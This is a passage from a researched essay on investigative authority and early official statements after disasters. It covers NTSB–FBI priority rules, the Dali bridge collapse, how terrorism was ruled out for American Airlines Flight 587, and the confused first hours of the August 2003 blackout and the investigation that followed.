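The NTSB overhauled its investigation rules in June 2017. One of them, section 831.5 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, lists what the Board's priority includes. The version on FindLaw, current to January 2025, gives the Board the "first right" to see wreckage and information and to interview witnesses, and "exclusive authority" to decide when and how to test evidence. Under these terms, Marx would not have needed anyone's permission to bring a camera into the hangar. Other federal agencies may investigate, but the Board expects them to coordinate with its investigator-in-charge so that they do not interfere with its investigation.

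The rule makes an exception for suspected crimes where it sets out the Board's priority, but not in the lines on access and testing. Read literally, it would leave the NTSB in control of testing even after a handoff. The FBI would surely reply that priority consists of these rights to access and testing, and it would probably win, because a regulation cannot override a statute. The rule also provides for agencies to exchange information about an accident without the qualifier "appropriate", but the Board probably could not use its own regulation to make the FBI disclose more than the statute requires.

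In practice the NTSB seems to expect stronger evidence than the statute requires. A slide in Kontanis (2022), *An Introduction to the NTSB*, a presentation by the head of the Board's disaster assistance division, states that investigators assume an air crash is an accident unless evidence indicates an intentional act. If it does, the investigation formally passes to the FBI, and the NTSB continues to provide expertise. The NTSB's *Responding to a transportation accident*, a guide for police, states that the Board will defer to them once someone discovers "evidence of criminal intent". Both descriptions fit the old custom better than a test of what "may have" happened. But if the Attorney General and the Board disagreed about a case, the statute would decide it. Kontanis also puts the FBI's staff at about 35,000, more than 80 times the Board's, so the Board would still find it hard to assert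 its authority at a crowded scene.

### A parallel inquiry in Baltimore

The FBI can investigate without taking over from the NTSB, as it did with the container ship *Dali*. On 26 March 2024 the ship lost power and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore, which collapsed, killing six men working on it. Officials said that day that they had no sign of terrorism, and the NTSB led the safety investigation. Three weeks later, while the NTSB was still investigating, FBI agents boarded the ship with court authorisation. They did not need to suspect an attack, because under federal law a ship's officer whose negligence causes a death can go to prison.

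The NTSB had no priority to give up in this case, because the clause that puts its investigations first excludes major marine casualties, for which the Coast Guard has traditionally had priority. The Board had asked Congress to change this in 1999, but the House committee did not think it necessary. Even in an air crash, suspicion of negligence alone would not meet the test for a handoff. The FBI and the NTSB would also run parallel investigations there, but the NTSB's would have priority. Kontanis warns that a concurrent criminal investigation complicates releasing information to the public.

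## American Airlines Flight 587, November 2001: how terrorism was ruled out

The 2000 law had been in force for a year when American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York on 12 November 2001, two months after the attacks of 11 September. The Airbus A300 had just left Kennedy airport for Santo Domingo when it came down in Belle Harbor, a neighbourhood of Queens, killing all 260 people on board and five on the ground. There was even more reason to fear an attack than in 1996, yet the NTSB led the investigation from the first day, and about four hours after the crash its chairman was calling it an accident.

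### The first day

The aircraft crashed at about 9.16 a.m. At 9.25 an officer brought President Bush a note about the crash during a National Security Council meeting. According to that day's White House press briefing (2001), Tom Ridge, the president's homeland security adviser, immediately began a conference call with the Attorney General, the FBI's director and officials from the FAA and the Defense Department, among others.

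The FAA closed four airports in the New York area and considered going further, but left the rest of the country's airports open. Mayor Rudolph Giuliani put the city's emergency services on their highest alert, and the authorities closed the bridges and tunnels to incoming traffic. Most of the crossings reopened by mid-afternoon, according to PBS NewsHour's *Plane Crashes in New York* (2001). By then, LaGuardia and Newark airports were returning to normal, while Kennedy was accepting arrivals but not departures.

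At 12.08 p.m. the president's spokesman, Ari Fleischer, announced that the NTSB was the lead agency. He said the government had received no credible threat, but he would not call the crash an accident. "We have not ruled anything in, not ruled anything out," he told reporters. He knew that other officials were saying privately that there was no evidence of terrorism, but he neither disputed nor repeated this. He also denied that any government official had spoken of an explosion on board, although *Safety Board investigating NYC crash as an accident* (Lewis, 2001) attributed that claim to an unnamed senior official.

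The NTSB's new chairman, Marion Blakey, went further in a briefing that CNN carried soon after 1.18 p.m. She said the NTSB was in charge "because all information we have currently is that this is an accident" (CNN, *NTSB Press Conference; Flight Data Recorder Found*, 2001). At the time, her staff were still checking the passenger list.

Other officials offered similar reassurance that day. Governor George Pataki said the pilot might have tried to dump fuel over Jamaica Bay, which would suggest he had noticed a mechanical fault. The NTSB's later account of the flight includes no such attempt. The FBI said it had no indication of a terrorist attack. Blakey soon said "everything points to an accident", but HeraldNet's *Crash believed an accident* reported that officials at the FAA, the FBI and the White House also said they could not rule out sabotage.

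### Who led

The Attorney General was on Ridge's conference call and could have used the 2000 law that morning to give the FBI priority. Neither the White House nor the NTSB reported that he did, or that the FBI asked him to. The head of the FBI's New York office went to the scene, and agents and police officers canvassed the surrounding streets for witnesses. Blakey told reporters she had spoken to FBI director Robert Mueller. Eight days after the crash, the NTSB (2001) described the FBI as "an active participant" in its investigation.

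The law gives the NTSB the lead before anyone knows the cause of a crash, so Blakey was wrong to imply that the agency needed evidence of an accident to take charge. Reporters made the same assumption. One asked Fleischer whether the NTSB's role meant that the government believed the crash was an accident, and CNN's anchor called it "a very clear sign from the government". The choice of lead agency thus became an informal public statement about the cause. Naming the NTSB reassured people regardless of the evidence, and handing the investigation to the FBI would probably have alarmed them.

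### From no evidence of terrorism to evidence of an accident

Blakey had very little evidence when she first called the crash an accident. Controllers had heard nothing unusual from the crew, but they had received no distress call from TWA 800 or Pan Am 103 either. Nobody had made a credible threat, though attackers often give no warning. Searchers had found engine parts some distance from the crater, but a bomb could explain that as well as an engine failure. Investigators had no evidence of terrorism after looking for only four hours. Jim McKenna, an aviation journalist on the same CNN broadcast, said there was "absolutely no way to tell at this point" and expected the FBI to work alongside the NTSB for a few weeks unless the flight data settled the question.

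Blakey also mistakenly announced that searchers had found the flight data recorder, when they had found the cockpit voice recorder. They found the flight data recorder on Tuesday, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jet Crash Inquiry Shifts to Tail Section Breakup*.

The first theory of an accident was also wrong. On Monday investigators suspected that the aircraft had lost one or both engines because of a fault, but by Tuesday George Black, the Board member at the scene, reported no sign of catastrophic engine failure or of birds in the engines. A retired airline captain then suspected from a reading of the rudder's trim mechanism that the right engine had failed, but the NTSB later found that the trim had been close to neutral.

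The tail fin, which salvage crews pulled from Jamaica Bay on Monday about a mile from the main wreckage, was a better clue. The fin and the rudder, the movable surface attached to it, were the first pieces along the wreckage path, followed by the engines and then the crash site, so the break-up had begun at the tail. This made an explosion in the cabin less likely but did not rule out sabotage of the tail, which the Los Angeles Times listed as one possible reason for losing a fin.

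The recorders supplied the first strong evidence of an accident. The voice recording captured the airframe rattling, the captain remarking on turbulence from the aircraft ahead, and then a second rattle. The first officer, Sten Molin, called for more power, and then the pilots began to lose control. The recording continued for another 17 seconds, whereas the TWA 800 recorder had picked up only a fraction of a second of loud noise before it stopped. According to the Arizona Daily Wildcat's *Crash looking more like accident* (2001), Blakey said on 19 November that the complete transcript, including background noises, gave no indication of a bomb.

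On 15 November, investigators announced that flight data showed the aircraft had moved sharply sideways three times after crossing the wake of a Japan Air Lines 747, as reported in The Seattle Times' *Turbulence from 747 likely caused New York crash* (2001). Five days later, the NTSB added that these movements coincided with rudder movements. Investigators could now trace a sequence from the wake to the rudder, the sideways forces and the loss of the fin without needing a bomb to explain it, although they still did not know what had moved the rudder.

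The NTSB's updates of November, December and January mention no tests for explosive residue, so a negative result is not among the known reasons for ruling out a bomb. In January the NTSB said only that it had found no physical evidence of an explosion or fire in flight. Residue could mislead investigators anyway, as the TWA 800 case had shown.

Blakey's conclusion was therefore right, but she stated it too confidently on the first day, when Fleischer's wording was closer to what the government knew. By 15 November the evidence supported her conclusion.

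### Why the tail came off

When a reporter asked on Tuesday why the fin had broken off, Black told him to call back in about a year. In January 2002 the NTSB still could not say whether a pilot or a mechanical fault had moved the rudder. It did not explain why the fin broke off until nearly three years after the crash.

The Board adopted its final report, *In-Flight Separation of Vertical Stabilizer*, on 26 October 2004. It found that the fin broke off under loads created by the first officer's "unnecessary and excessive rudder pedal inputs". When the aircraft met the 747's wake for the second time, Molin pushed the pedals right, then left, then right again, and kept alternating for about seven seconds. Each reversal swung the nose sideways, and the next came while the aircraft was still swinging. By the end, its nose was pointing 11 to 12 degrees to one side of the oncoming air.

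Engineers design a fin for a limit load, the greatest load they expect in service, and it must survive 1.5 times that load. The Board estimated that the load on Flight 587's fin was between 1.83 and 2.14 times the limit, so the fin had withstood more than its design required. The right rear attachment broke first, and the rest of the fin gave way immediately. The broken attachments showed signs of overload and no sign of fatigue.

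Investigators tested another A300 to find out what had moved Flight 587's rudder. The recorded pattern did not match Flight 587's when the rudder was moved by the autopilot or the yaw damper, a device that steadies the aircraft. Only a pilot pressing the pedals could reproduce Flight 587's pattern.

The cockpit conversation makes it very unlikely that Molin did this on purpose, a natural question after EgyptAir 990. The captain asked Molin whether he was all right, Molin said he was fine, and the captain urged him to "hang onto it". Molin kept asking for power. Both men seem to have thought they were fighting the wake, and the captain was still saying "get out of it" after the fin had come off.

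The Board named two contributing factors: the design of the A300-600's rudder system and parts of American's Advanced Aircraft Maneuvering Program, which taught pilots to recover from upsets. Airbus wanted the emphasis on the training, while American wanted it on the rudder system. AVweb's *Flight 587 Blamefest* describes the competing public submissions that they and the pilots' union filed in 2004.

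There was good evidence against the design. The pedals had moved about 3.7 inches each way during Molin's check on the ground. In flight, a limiter restricts the rudder as speed rises, and his first pushes at 240 knots moved the pedals only 1.7 inches. Airbus itself calculated that about 30 pounds of force was enough to reach the rudder's limit at that speed. A startled pilot could easily push that hard. The A300-600 and its close relative, the A310, had each been in three incidents in which pilots used the pedals and the load on the fin exceeded its limit. An older A300 model had flown more hours than either without one.

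Airbus could reply that Molin had pushed with up to 140 pounds, far more than he needed. It could also point to American's training. Airbus, Boeing and the FAA had all written to American before the crash with concerns about how it taught pilots to use the rudder, according to RVS's *American Airlines Flight 587, A300-B4, In-Flight Break-up, New York, November 2001*. American denied teaching the technique they objected to. But another American A300 had exceeded the limit load by 50% in 1997, after its pilots made several alternating rudder inputs.

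Training at American cannot be the whole explanation, however, because a German airline's A310 had suffered a similar overload in 1991. The Board was probably right to cite both factors. Learmount reports in *Accident investigation needs an atmosphere of calm to be effective* that Board member Carol Carmody thought playing down the training meant playing down its effect on what Molin did.

American and the pilots' union were parties to the investigation, and Airbus advised the French investigators who took part. American and Airbus were therefore disputing the crash of Flight 587 from inside the investigation. The NTSB needed the expertise of both companies, and both had a large financial interest in the result. Despite their dispute, the NTSB sent the FAA recommendations in February 2002 on how pilots should use the rudder, while the cause of the rudder movements was still unknown.

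### Witnesses who saw fire

Some people on the ground were sure the aircraft was burning before it broke up. In January 2002 six of them, including a retired firefighter and a recently retired police lieutenant, wrote to the NTSB asking to testify in public. They accused the agency of ignoring witnesses and ruling out terrorism too soon, as Lehmann (2002) reported in *Witnesses Saw AA 587 Explode in Flames*. That month the NTSB said most witnesses had not mentioned fire or smoke, but its final count contradicted this.

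The NTSB's *Witness Group Factual Report* (2002) covers 354 people who saw the aircraft in flight.

| What the witness reported | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fire on the aircraft | 198 | 56% |
| An explosion | 36 | 10% |
| Specifically no fire | 77 | 22% |

Of those who reported fire, 83 placed it on the fuselage and only 10 on the tail.

The Board concluded that most of these people had seen real flames, but after the fin broke off. As the aircraft tumbled, the engines tore away and released fuel, which may have ignited. The disturbed airflow had probably also made the engines surge, which can produce visible flames. Testing this explanation requires the individual accounts, because the survey did not record when each witness saw the fire.

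A man two miles away saw the tail come off and then, a second or two later, something ignite near the left engine, which is the order the Board proposed. A driver near the Marine Parkway Bridge described a different order. He said the aircraft seemed to be flying level when white smoke puffed from its right side, followed within two or three seconds by an explosion and then by falling debris. But he thought everything he saw, up to the crash, took about ten seconds, and the aircraft hit the ground about 16 seconds after losing its fin. If his estimate is even roughly right, the fin had come off before he saw any smoke. As with TWA 800, witnesses could describe a fire accurately and still mistake a consequence of the break-up for its cause.

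The NTSB also had much better access to witnesses than it had after the TWA Flight 800 crash in 1996, when it waited 21 months to learn their names. The FBI gave the NTSB's witness group, which included members from American Airlines and two unions, about 85 interview summaries before the group left New York on 17 November. The group also sent out 355 questionnaires so that people could describe what they had seen in their own words, and it gave those accounts priority over police and FBI summaries.

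### The shoe-bomb claim

In August 2004, two months before the Board finished its report, Canada's National Post published a claim that an al-Qaeda member had destroyed the aircraft. Forum user Trip Confirmed (2004) reposted the article in *American 587 No Accident?*. The alleged bomber was Abderraouf Jdey, a Canadian citizen from Montreal who had trained in Afghanistan with some of the 11 September hijackers and recorded a "martyrdom" video.

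The claim that Jdey had used a shoe bomb came from a Canadian intelligence memo of May 2002. A captured operative, Mohammed Mansour Jabarah, had told Canadian agents that he heard it from another al-Qaeda member, Abu Abdelrahman. The memo rated its source as of "unknown reliability". Jabarah himself had doubted the story until he saw it on a jihadist website, which may have been repeating the same rumour.

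The NTSB's spokesman, Ted Lopatkiewicz, answered, "We have seen no evidence of anything other than an accident here." He said there was evidence that a fin had come off, but none that anything had happened in the cabin. He added that no evidence of a crime had been found, "at least that's been relayed to us". The qualification was fair because the NTSB depended on the FBI and the intelligence agencies for information about suspects.

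In the Middle East Forum's *Why Did American Airlines 587 Crash?*, Daniel Pipes, who led the forum, called the story "a real lead", though he admitted it was not "rock-hard". He wanted the authorities to search Kennedy's security tapes for Jdey. This was sensible, because Jdey used many aliases and might not have been on the passenger list under his own name. But the American authorities evidently did not think he had died in Queens. The FBI issued an alert for him in 2002, and in May 2004 the Attorney General named him among seven al-Qaeda associates the FBI was still seeking.

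The physical evidence against the claim is much stronger. The rudder movements began before the aircraft broke up, matched a pilot's use of the pedals and put enough load on the fin to break it, so no bomb is needed to explain the breakup. The voice recorder picked up thumps in the seconds before the fin came off, which could be taken as signs of a bomb, but the pilots spoke several times after the first thumps and neither mentioned an explosion.

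### Why officials were so quick

After the first day, the investigation moved faster than TWA 800's mostly because the evidence was easier to get. The wreckage lay in city streets and a nearby bay, so investigators had the fin and the voice recorder within hours and the flight data the next day. Most of TWA 800, by contrast, was still on the sea floor after a week. Flight 587's recorders had also both run long enough to capture the start of the break-up.

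The evidence does not explain Blakey's confidence on Monday, before anyone had read the flight data. The law may have helped, since officials knew the NTSB was in charge until the Attorney General decided otherwise. But the NTSB had priority in 1996 too, and the new test would have let the Attorney General hand the case to the FBI on quite weak grounds, perhaps just an unexplained crash in New York two months after 11 September. Restraint by the Justice Department and early contact between Blakey and Mueller probably mattered more than the wording of the law.

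Officials also had an interest in keeping the public calm, which could have encouraged them to call the crash an accident early. The Daily Bruin (2001) reported "intense concern" inside an administration already dealing with the September attacks and the anthrax letters, and Fleischer used his briefing to say that Americans should keep travelling. But the White House, which had the most to gain from reassuring people, was more cautious in public than the NTSB, and the flight data later supported the NTSB's judgement.

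## The first hours of the August 2003 blackout: official statements and cross-border blame

Shortly after 4 p.m. on 14 August 2003, electricity failed across parts of eight American states and Ontario. No agency was clearly in charge of the investigation, as the NTSB had been when Flight 587 crashed less than two years earlier. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), and some parts of the United States had no power for four days. The two countries' leaders set up the task force the day after the blackout began. On the first evening, officials in both countries gave the public explanations, although none of them knew the cause.

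### Who said what on 14 August

CNN broadcast many of the early statements live, and its transcript titles show how little anyone knew about the cause: *Niagara Mohawk Power Grid Overloaded May Be Outage Cause* (2003) at 4.37 p.m., *No Evidence Yet Outage is Terror Related* (2003) at 5.00, *Still No Sign Of A Cause To New York Blackout* (2003) at 6.35 and *Conflicting Reports About What Caused Black Out* (2003) at 8.32. CBS News' *U.S., Canada Play Blame Game* gives the fullest account of the quarrel between the two countries.

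| Time (Eastern) | Who said what | Evidence | What became of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.37 p.m. | A Homeland Security official tells CNN that the department does not know whether this is an attack | None yet | The department's analysts reached a view about ten minutes later |
| Minutes later | A New York state official says the Niagara Mohawk power grid is overloaded, probably a natural occurrence and not terrorism | None given | CNN repeated it until the lightning story replaced it |
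| About 4.45 p.m. | Homeland Security analysts conclude that this was not a terrorist attack | Talks with the FBI, the CIA, New York police and utilities | It stood, but the department was still looking into it the next morning |
| 5.52 p.m. | Mayor Michael Bloomberg says there is no evidence of terrorism and places the failure in northern New York or southern Canada | Con Edison, the city's power company, which did not know the cause | It stood on terrorism, but by 16 August suspicion had moved to Ohio |
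| 6.35 p.m. | The Edison Electric Institute, the American utilities' trade body, tells CNN that a high-voltage link to Canada seems to have failed | None given | It lasted until suspicion moved to Ohio |
| By 8.14 p.m. | The office of Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, says lightning struck a power plant on the American side of Niagara | "We have been informed" | The plant's owner had denied it by 8.32 |
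| 8.24 p.m. | President Bush rules out terrorism | A preliminary report, with the lightning story still unchecked | It stood |
| By 8.32 p.m. | Canadian officials say it was a fire, still on the New York side | None given | The plant was running normally |
| Later | Canada's defence minister, John McCallum, says the fire was at a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania | Various sources, some of them American, according to CBS News | Pennsylvania denied it and he backed off |
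| That evening | Governor George Pataki's office says the likeliest cause is a transmission problem from Canada | None given | It lasted until suspicion moved to Ohio |

### From "no evidence" to "for certain"

Officials had reasonable grounds to doubt an attack before they knew the cause. When a power line shuts down, its load moves to other lines, which may overload and shut down in turn, so a blackout in eight states did not require attacks in eight places. New York had big blackouts in 1965 and 1977, and neither was caused by an attack. The day was also the city's first very hot one after a mild summer, and heat strains a grid.

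The usual signs of an attack were also absent. The FBI told CNN that there had been no warnings. A fire or explosion reported early on at a Con Edison plant in Manhattan turned out to be thick black smoke, which boilers normally produce when they shut down, as Bloomberg explained in CNN's *Mayor Michael Bloomberg Holds a Press Conference on Wide-Scale Power Outage* (2003). In CNN's *Cities Address Security Issues As Black Out Continues* (2003), the security analyst Kelly McCann said he had immediately thought of a second attack timed to exploit the darkness, but none came.

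All this justified saying that there was no evidence of terrorism, or that terrorism was unlikely, and Washington's first public statements went no further. At about 5 p.m. the Department of Homeland Security said only that it was working to determine the cause. CNN's anchor nevertheless told viewers several times that the department had said the blackout was not terrorism, until the correspondent John King came back on air to "correct the impression" that the federal government had ruled it out.

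At 8.24 p.m. President Bush said he thought he could say "for certain" that the blackout was not a terrorist act (Bush 2003, *Remarks on the Power Blackout in Portions of North America*). A few minutes later CNN, which did not yet have the tape, quoted him as saying "This was not, this was not a terrorist attack", without the "I think".

But officials had learned almost nothing about the cause since 5 o'clock. In his next sentence Bush said that they were still checking the report of lightning. Without knowing how the failure began, they could not be certain that it wasn't sabotage. The fact that failures spread did not rule sabotage out, because if one broken line can black out eight states, so can one that somebody has cut, perhaps in a field where nobody would hear an explosion. An overload did not rule it out either, since cutting a line overloads the lines that remain. Almost everyone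 was looking at Niagara, and nobody had yet inspected the place where the failure began.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Blackout and the Question of Homeland Security* (2003), written about two days later, criticised this certainty. It quoted a newspaper report that Homeland Security's analysts had reached their conclusion at about 4.45 p.m., and asked whether they had done so merely because they had no explosion, no suspect and no intercepted "chatter". It noted that nobody had claimed responsibility immediately after 11 September either, and that in November 2002 Osama bin Laden had urged his followers to strike at the "joints of the American economy". The essay's criticism of how sure officials sounded was fair, but it offered no evidence of an attack, and its authors had been warning about the grid since 2001.

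The agencies may also have been reassuring each other rather than reaching their views independently. Homeland Security had consulted the New York police. Michael Sheehan, the police department's deputy commissioner for terrorism, told reporters, "We've talked to Washington and there are rumors, but none of them pans out," according to The Washington Times (2003).

The New York police handled the uncertainty well by taking precautions without announcing a cause. Police Commissioner Raymond Kelly said they had not been sure of the cause at first, so they sent out the teams that guard sensitive sites and opened an alternate command post. They kept the guards in place even after an attack seemed unlikely.

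Officials had good reason to reassure people. Thousands of New Yorkers were walking home or stuck in the subway, and an economist told CNN that investors had rushed into government bonds, as they tend to when uncertain. But Bloomberg's "no evidence" probably calmed people about as well as Bush's "for certain", and Bloomberg would not have had to retract it if someone had found a damaged pylon the next day. Homeland Security's position on Friday morning was closer to the mayor's. CNN (2003) reported that the department took 45 minutes to say that terrorism was probably not the cause, and that it would keep investigating.

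### Lightning, fire and the other side of the border

The lightning claim reached the public about four hours after the blackout began. *Power outage in North East* (Stewart, 2003), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, mentioned it at 8.14 p.m., citing the Associated Press. Four minutes later, CNN was reporting that lightning had struck the Niagara Mohawk grid, attributing the claim to Chrétien's office.

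It was reasonable to suspect lightning, which had started the 1977 blackout, but this claim was easy to check. The New York Power Authority, which owns the big hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls, said it had recorded no strike and had generated power all day. A reporter who went to the plant found the lights on. National Weather Service officials said the closest lightning that day had been near Chicago, according to The Electricity Forum's *Origin of Blackout Remains A Mystery*.

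The nuclear claim was just as weak. Pennsylvania's emergency agency had a direct line to each of the state's five nuclear plants, and all five were running at full power. "There's not even a trash can fire," the agency's spokeswoman said. McCallum backed away from some of these theories, but his spokesman still insisted that the source was an outage at a power plant in the north-eastern United States.

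Chrétien was on holiday in Quebec. The Southeast Missourian's *Canadian emergency system struggles with first test after 9/11* reports that his Ottawa office had no emergency generator, so his aides wrote their first statement by hand, by candlelight. McCallum, the defence minister, was also responsible for civil emergencies, which helps to explain why he was discussing power plants. His spokesman said that some of the information had come from the United States. If so, the story that Americans were denying may have come from other Americans.

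American officials blamed Canada in vaguer terms. Pataki said, "We all are wondering what caused this," according to NNBW's *Huge power blackout hits U.S., Canada*, but his office pointed to Canadian transmission. That claim lasted longer than the one about lightning, partly because it was so vague. Anyone could check a reported fire by calling the named plant, but nobody could quickly disprove "a transmission problem".

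Each side had some evidence that it was not to blame. Ontario's power company said it had seen nothing wrong on its system before the outage, and the New York Power Authority said the same of its plants. Both seem to have been right, because the task force later traced the start of the blackout to Ohio. Officials on each side had assumed that if the blackout had not started on their own system, it had started across the border, overlooking that both systems were connected to others. Canadian officials were right that it began in the United States but wrong about the two states they named.

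Niagara Mohawk, the company CNN had named all afternoon, told reporters afterwards that it had found no obvious physical damage to its equipment and still had no idea what had happened, according to The Independent's *'A global superpower with a Third World electricity grid'*. By Saturday morning, attention had moved to Ohio, as the title of CNN's *Cleveland Power Line is Suspected of Causing Massive Black-Out* (2003) indicates.

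### The Blaster worm and a claim by al-Qaeda

By 5 p.m. on Thursday 14 August, within an hour of the blackout, government officials were asking security experts whether a computer worm called Blaster had anything to do with it. The worm had begun to spread that Monday, using a flaw in nearly every version of Microsoft Windows. CNN reported that some of the experts said no, while others thought the worm might have had a ripple effect.

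The timing suggested that a computer worm might have been involved, and utilities rely on computers to monitor and control the grid. A worm attack would not require anyone near a power line or leave blast damage, so the lack of an explosion did not rule one out. U.S. officials were still checking this possibility, which is another reason to think that Bush spoke too firmly.

A blackout caused by Blaster would also have been hard to classify. Someone had written the worm on purpose, but if it had reached a control room by chance, the blackout would have been the unintended result of a crime, neither an attack on the grid nor an ordinary accident. For an aircraft, the 2000 law would at least have given the Attorney General a test to apply and a way to transfer the lead, but nothing similar covered electricity.

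The other suspicion came from a claim of responsibility. A postscript added to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's essay as it went to press reported that a communiqué in al-Qaeda's name had appeared on an Arabic online forum and could not be verified. Within days of the blackout, a group calling itself the Abu Hafs Brigades was claiming it as "Operation Quick Lightning". Anyone who had followed the news might have chosen that name. Because anyone can post such a claim, it is weak evidence unless it contains details that only the attacker would know. The task force's security working group later examined both the worm and the claim.

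### No NTSB for the grid

The NTSB investigates aircraft and pipeline accidents, but not power line failures. No other body had a standing duty to find out why a grid had failed, with a team on call, priority over other investigators and an official to brief the press. CNN (2003) reported at 2 p.m. on Friday, almost 22 hours after the blackout began, that a team of investigators was "being put together now".

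Homeland Security had a strong claim to lead, because it coordinated the protection of critical infrastructure across the federal government. It spent the evening collecting information and talking to state and local officials, and its secretary, Tom Ridge, spoke to Bush several times. The Energy Department also had emergency duties under the Federal Response Plan. Its Office of Energy Assurance gathered information with other agencies, monitored the grid and helped the states respond, according to the department's *August 14 Blackout*. The two departments had not settled who was responsible for what. A month later, Denise Swink testified for the Energy Department that they were still working out an agreement (*Statement of Denise Swink*).

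The FBI, which would have led a criminal case, was trying to find out whether the cause was technical. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate transmission and wholesale electricity sales, shared information with the two departments. FERC's *Power Blackout* describes the agency's role in the later inquiry as assisting the Energy Department.

The North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), an industry organisation, probably knew more about the grid as a whole than any other body. It wrote the rules for keeping the system stable, but utilities did not have to follow them. That evening NERC said that the cause was unknown but did not appear to be a terrorist attack, and that the separate blackouts were likely, though not certain, to be related. This was one of the more careful statements, and Donelan (2003) passed it on to other network engineers at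 7.36 p.m. in *August 14 2003 Power Outages*. NERC planned its own investigation and then dropped it. Had it gone ahead, the industry would have been investigating itself, much as if the companies that take part in an NTSB investigation did so without the NTSB in charge.

In Canada, the prime minister's office and the defence minister gave most of the explanations for the blackout, while the provinces and their utilities handled the power supply. Ontario's premier, Ernie Eves, declared an emergency and asked people in non-essential jobs to stay home on Friday. The province's power company worked to separate its system from the American grid so it could restore power.

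A designated investigator would have given reporters someone to ask, perhaps with the authority to say that nobody knew yet, though it might not have prevented the mistakes, since even the NTSB's chairman had spoken too soon about Flight 587. It could also have started collecting evidence sooner. Investigators of an air crash usually have one wreck and two recorders, but the records of the blackout were in control rooms in two countries, held by companies that might be at fault. By Sunday the Midwest's grid operator had 10,000 pages of data and said it needed more. The trade magazine ENR reported that the Energy Department had sent investigators to gather information from grid operators, NERC and the utilities, while the chairman of a House committee was planning his own inquiry.

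## The US–Canada task force and its security working group

President Bush and Prime Minister Chrétien set up the joint task force on 15 August 2003 to find out why the power had failed and why the failure had spread, and to recommend ways to prevent another blackout. Spencer Abraham, the U.S. energy secretary, and Herb Dhaliwal, Canada's minister of natural resources, led it. John Efford later replaced Dhaliwal. The other American members were Tom Ridge, the homeland security secretary, and the chairmen of FERC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The other Canadian members were the heads of the national energy and nuclear regulators and the deputy prime minister, John Manley. According to ACHR News' *U.S.-Canadian Task Force Studies Blackout*, Manley sat as the minister responsible for border and security issues.

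Investigators began interviewing control-room operators on 19 August, and on 27 August Abraham and Dhaliwal announced three working groups. One studied the electric system, another studied the nuclear plants, and the third investigated whether anyone had caused the blackout on purpose. Specialists in accidents and in attacks therefore worked separately but answered to the same two ministers.

### The security group and its powers

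William Elliott and Robert Liscouski chaired the security group. Elliott was a security and intelligence official in the Privy Council Office, which serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and Liscouski was an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security. Two FBI officials were members, one of them the acting head of the section that investigates computer intrusions. Canada sent officials from its domestic intelligence service, its electronic intelligence agency and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). Each of the eight affected states had a member, and Ontario had two.

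The group divided its work among six teams. The RCMP and the CERT Coordination Center, a computer security institute at Carnegie Mellon University, led the team on computer networks. The RCMP shared the work on intelligence with Homeland Security and on the physical security of control rooms with the U.S. Secret Service. Two other teams looked at the companies' security procedures and at supporting systems such as cooling and backup power. Whenever the electric system group identified a possible cause, the sixth team checked with its engineers whether sabotage or hacking could have caused it.

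Most of the group's information came from seven organisations close to the start of the blackout. These included the power company FirstEnergy, two of its neighbours, the bodies that coordinated the region's grid, and General Electric (GE), which had made FirstEnergy's control software. The group also used transcripts of phone calls between control rooms, and police and intelligence reports.

In the United States, Abraham relied on two 1974 statutes that let his department question people, inspect energy companies' premises and copy their records. In Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the investigation was advisory. It could not compel evidence or witnesses, or search or seize anything, so it depended on what companies chose to disclose. This mattered little in 2003 because the blackout began at American companies. If it had begun in Ontario, as Governor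 Pataki's office suggested on the first evening, the investigators would have needed the voluntary cooperation of the companies under suspicion.

After the contradictory claims of 14 August, members of the working groups signed agreements to keep the companies' data confidential and to make no premature statements to the press. On 12 September the task force published a timeline of the main events, without saying which events had caused others or who was to blame.

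### How the blackout began

The investigators traced the blackout to northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy, based in Akron, ran the transmission lines. Current heats a power line, which makes it stretch and sag. If the line sags too close to a tree, current jumps to the tree and automatic switches disconnect the line. Other lines then take over its load, heat up and sag too. Abraham (2003), in *Remarks by Secretary of Energy Spencer Abraham*, explained that three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees that were too close. None of the three was carrying more than its official rating allowed.

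Operators can usually contain such a failure by deliberately cutting off some customers, a step called load shedding. The task force concluded that prompt load shedding would have kept the blackout within northern Ohio. But FirstEnergy's operators did not know they were losing lines, because their alarm software had stopped working without their noticing.

| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.40 p.m. | At the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which coordinates the region's grid, an engineer turns off the timer on a program that estimates the state of the grid, so that he can correct an error |
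| 1.30 p.m. | He goes to lunch and forgets to turn it back on |
| 2.14 p.m. | FirstEnergy's alarm software begins to malfunction |
| 2.41 p.m. | The server running the alarm software fails and a backup takes over |
| 2.54 p.m. | The backup server fails |
| 3.05 p.m. | The first of the three FirstEnergy lines fails |
| 3.32 p.m. | The second line fails, and the third follows soon afterwards |
| 3.41 p.m. | The lights flicker in FirstEnergy's own control centre as it loses grid power and switches to its emergency supply |
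| 3.42 p.m. | A dispatcher realises that the alarms are not working |
| 4.06 p.m. | Another large line in Ohio fails and the cascade begins |
| 4.11 p.m. | The Northeast separates from the rest of the eastern grid |

FirstEnergy's operators had worked without alarms for almost an hour and a half. They did not know they had a problem, so they did not warn their neighbours. MISO might have noticed the problem, but its program was not producing a reliable picture of the grid. At 3.09 p.m. MISO's engineer correctly told the control room that a line elsewhere in Ohio seemed to be out of service. The operators there checked their records and told him it was working. Twenty minutes later they learned that it had failed at 2.02 p.m.

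After 4.06 p.m., nobody could have intervened in time. The investigators counted more than 800 events, such as a line disconnecting or a generator shutting down, and most of them happened within six minutes. They took weeks to put these events in order because many of the recorders' clocks were out of sync.

To check the explanation, a team of about 40 people built a computer model of the grid as it was that afternoon. They compared it with the recorded data, then tested whether the grid could have survived each loss and whether load shedding would have saved it. Other investigators visited the places where the lines had short-circuited and examined the trees. *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by the industry organisation NERC, reports that each cause it names existed before the blackout and was necessary for it. It says that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose",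 and so blames the people responsible for keeping the lines clear.

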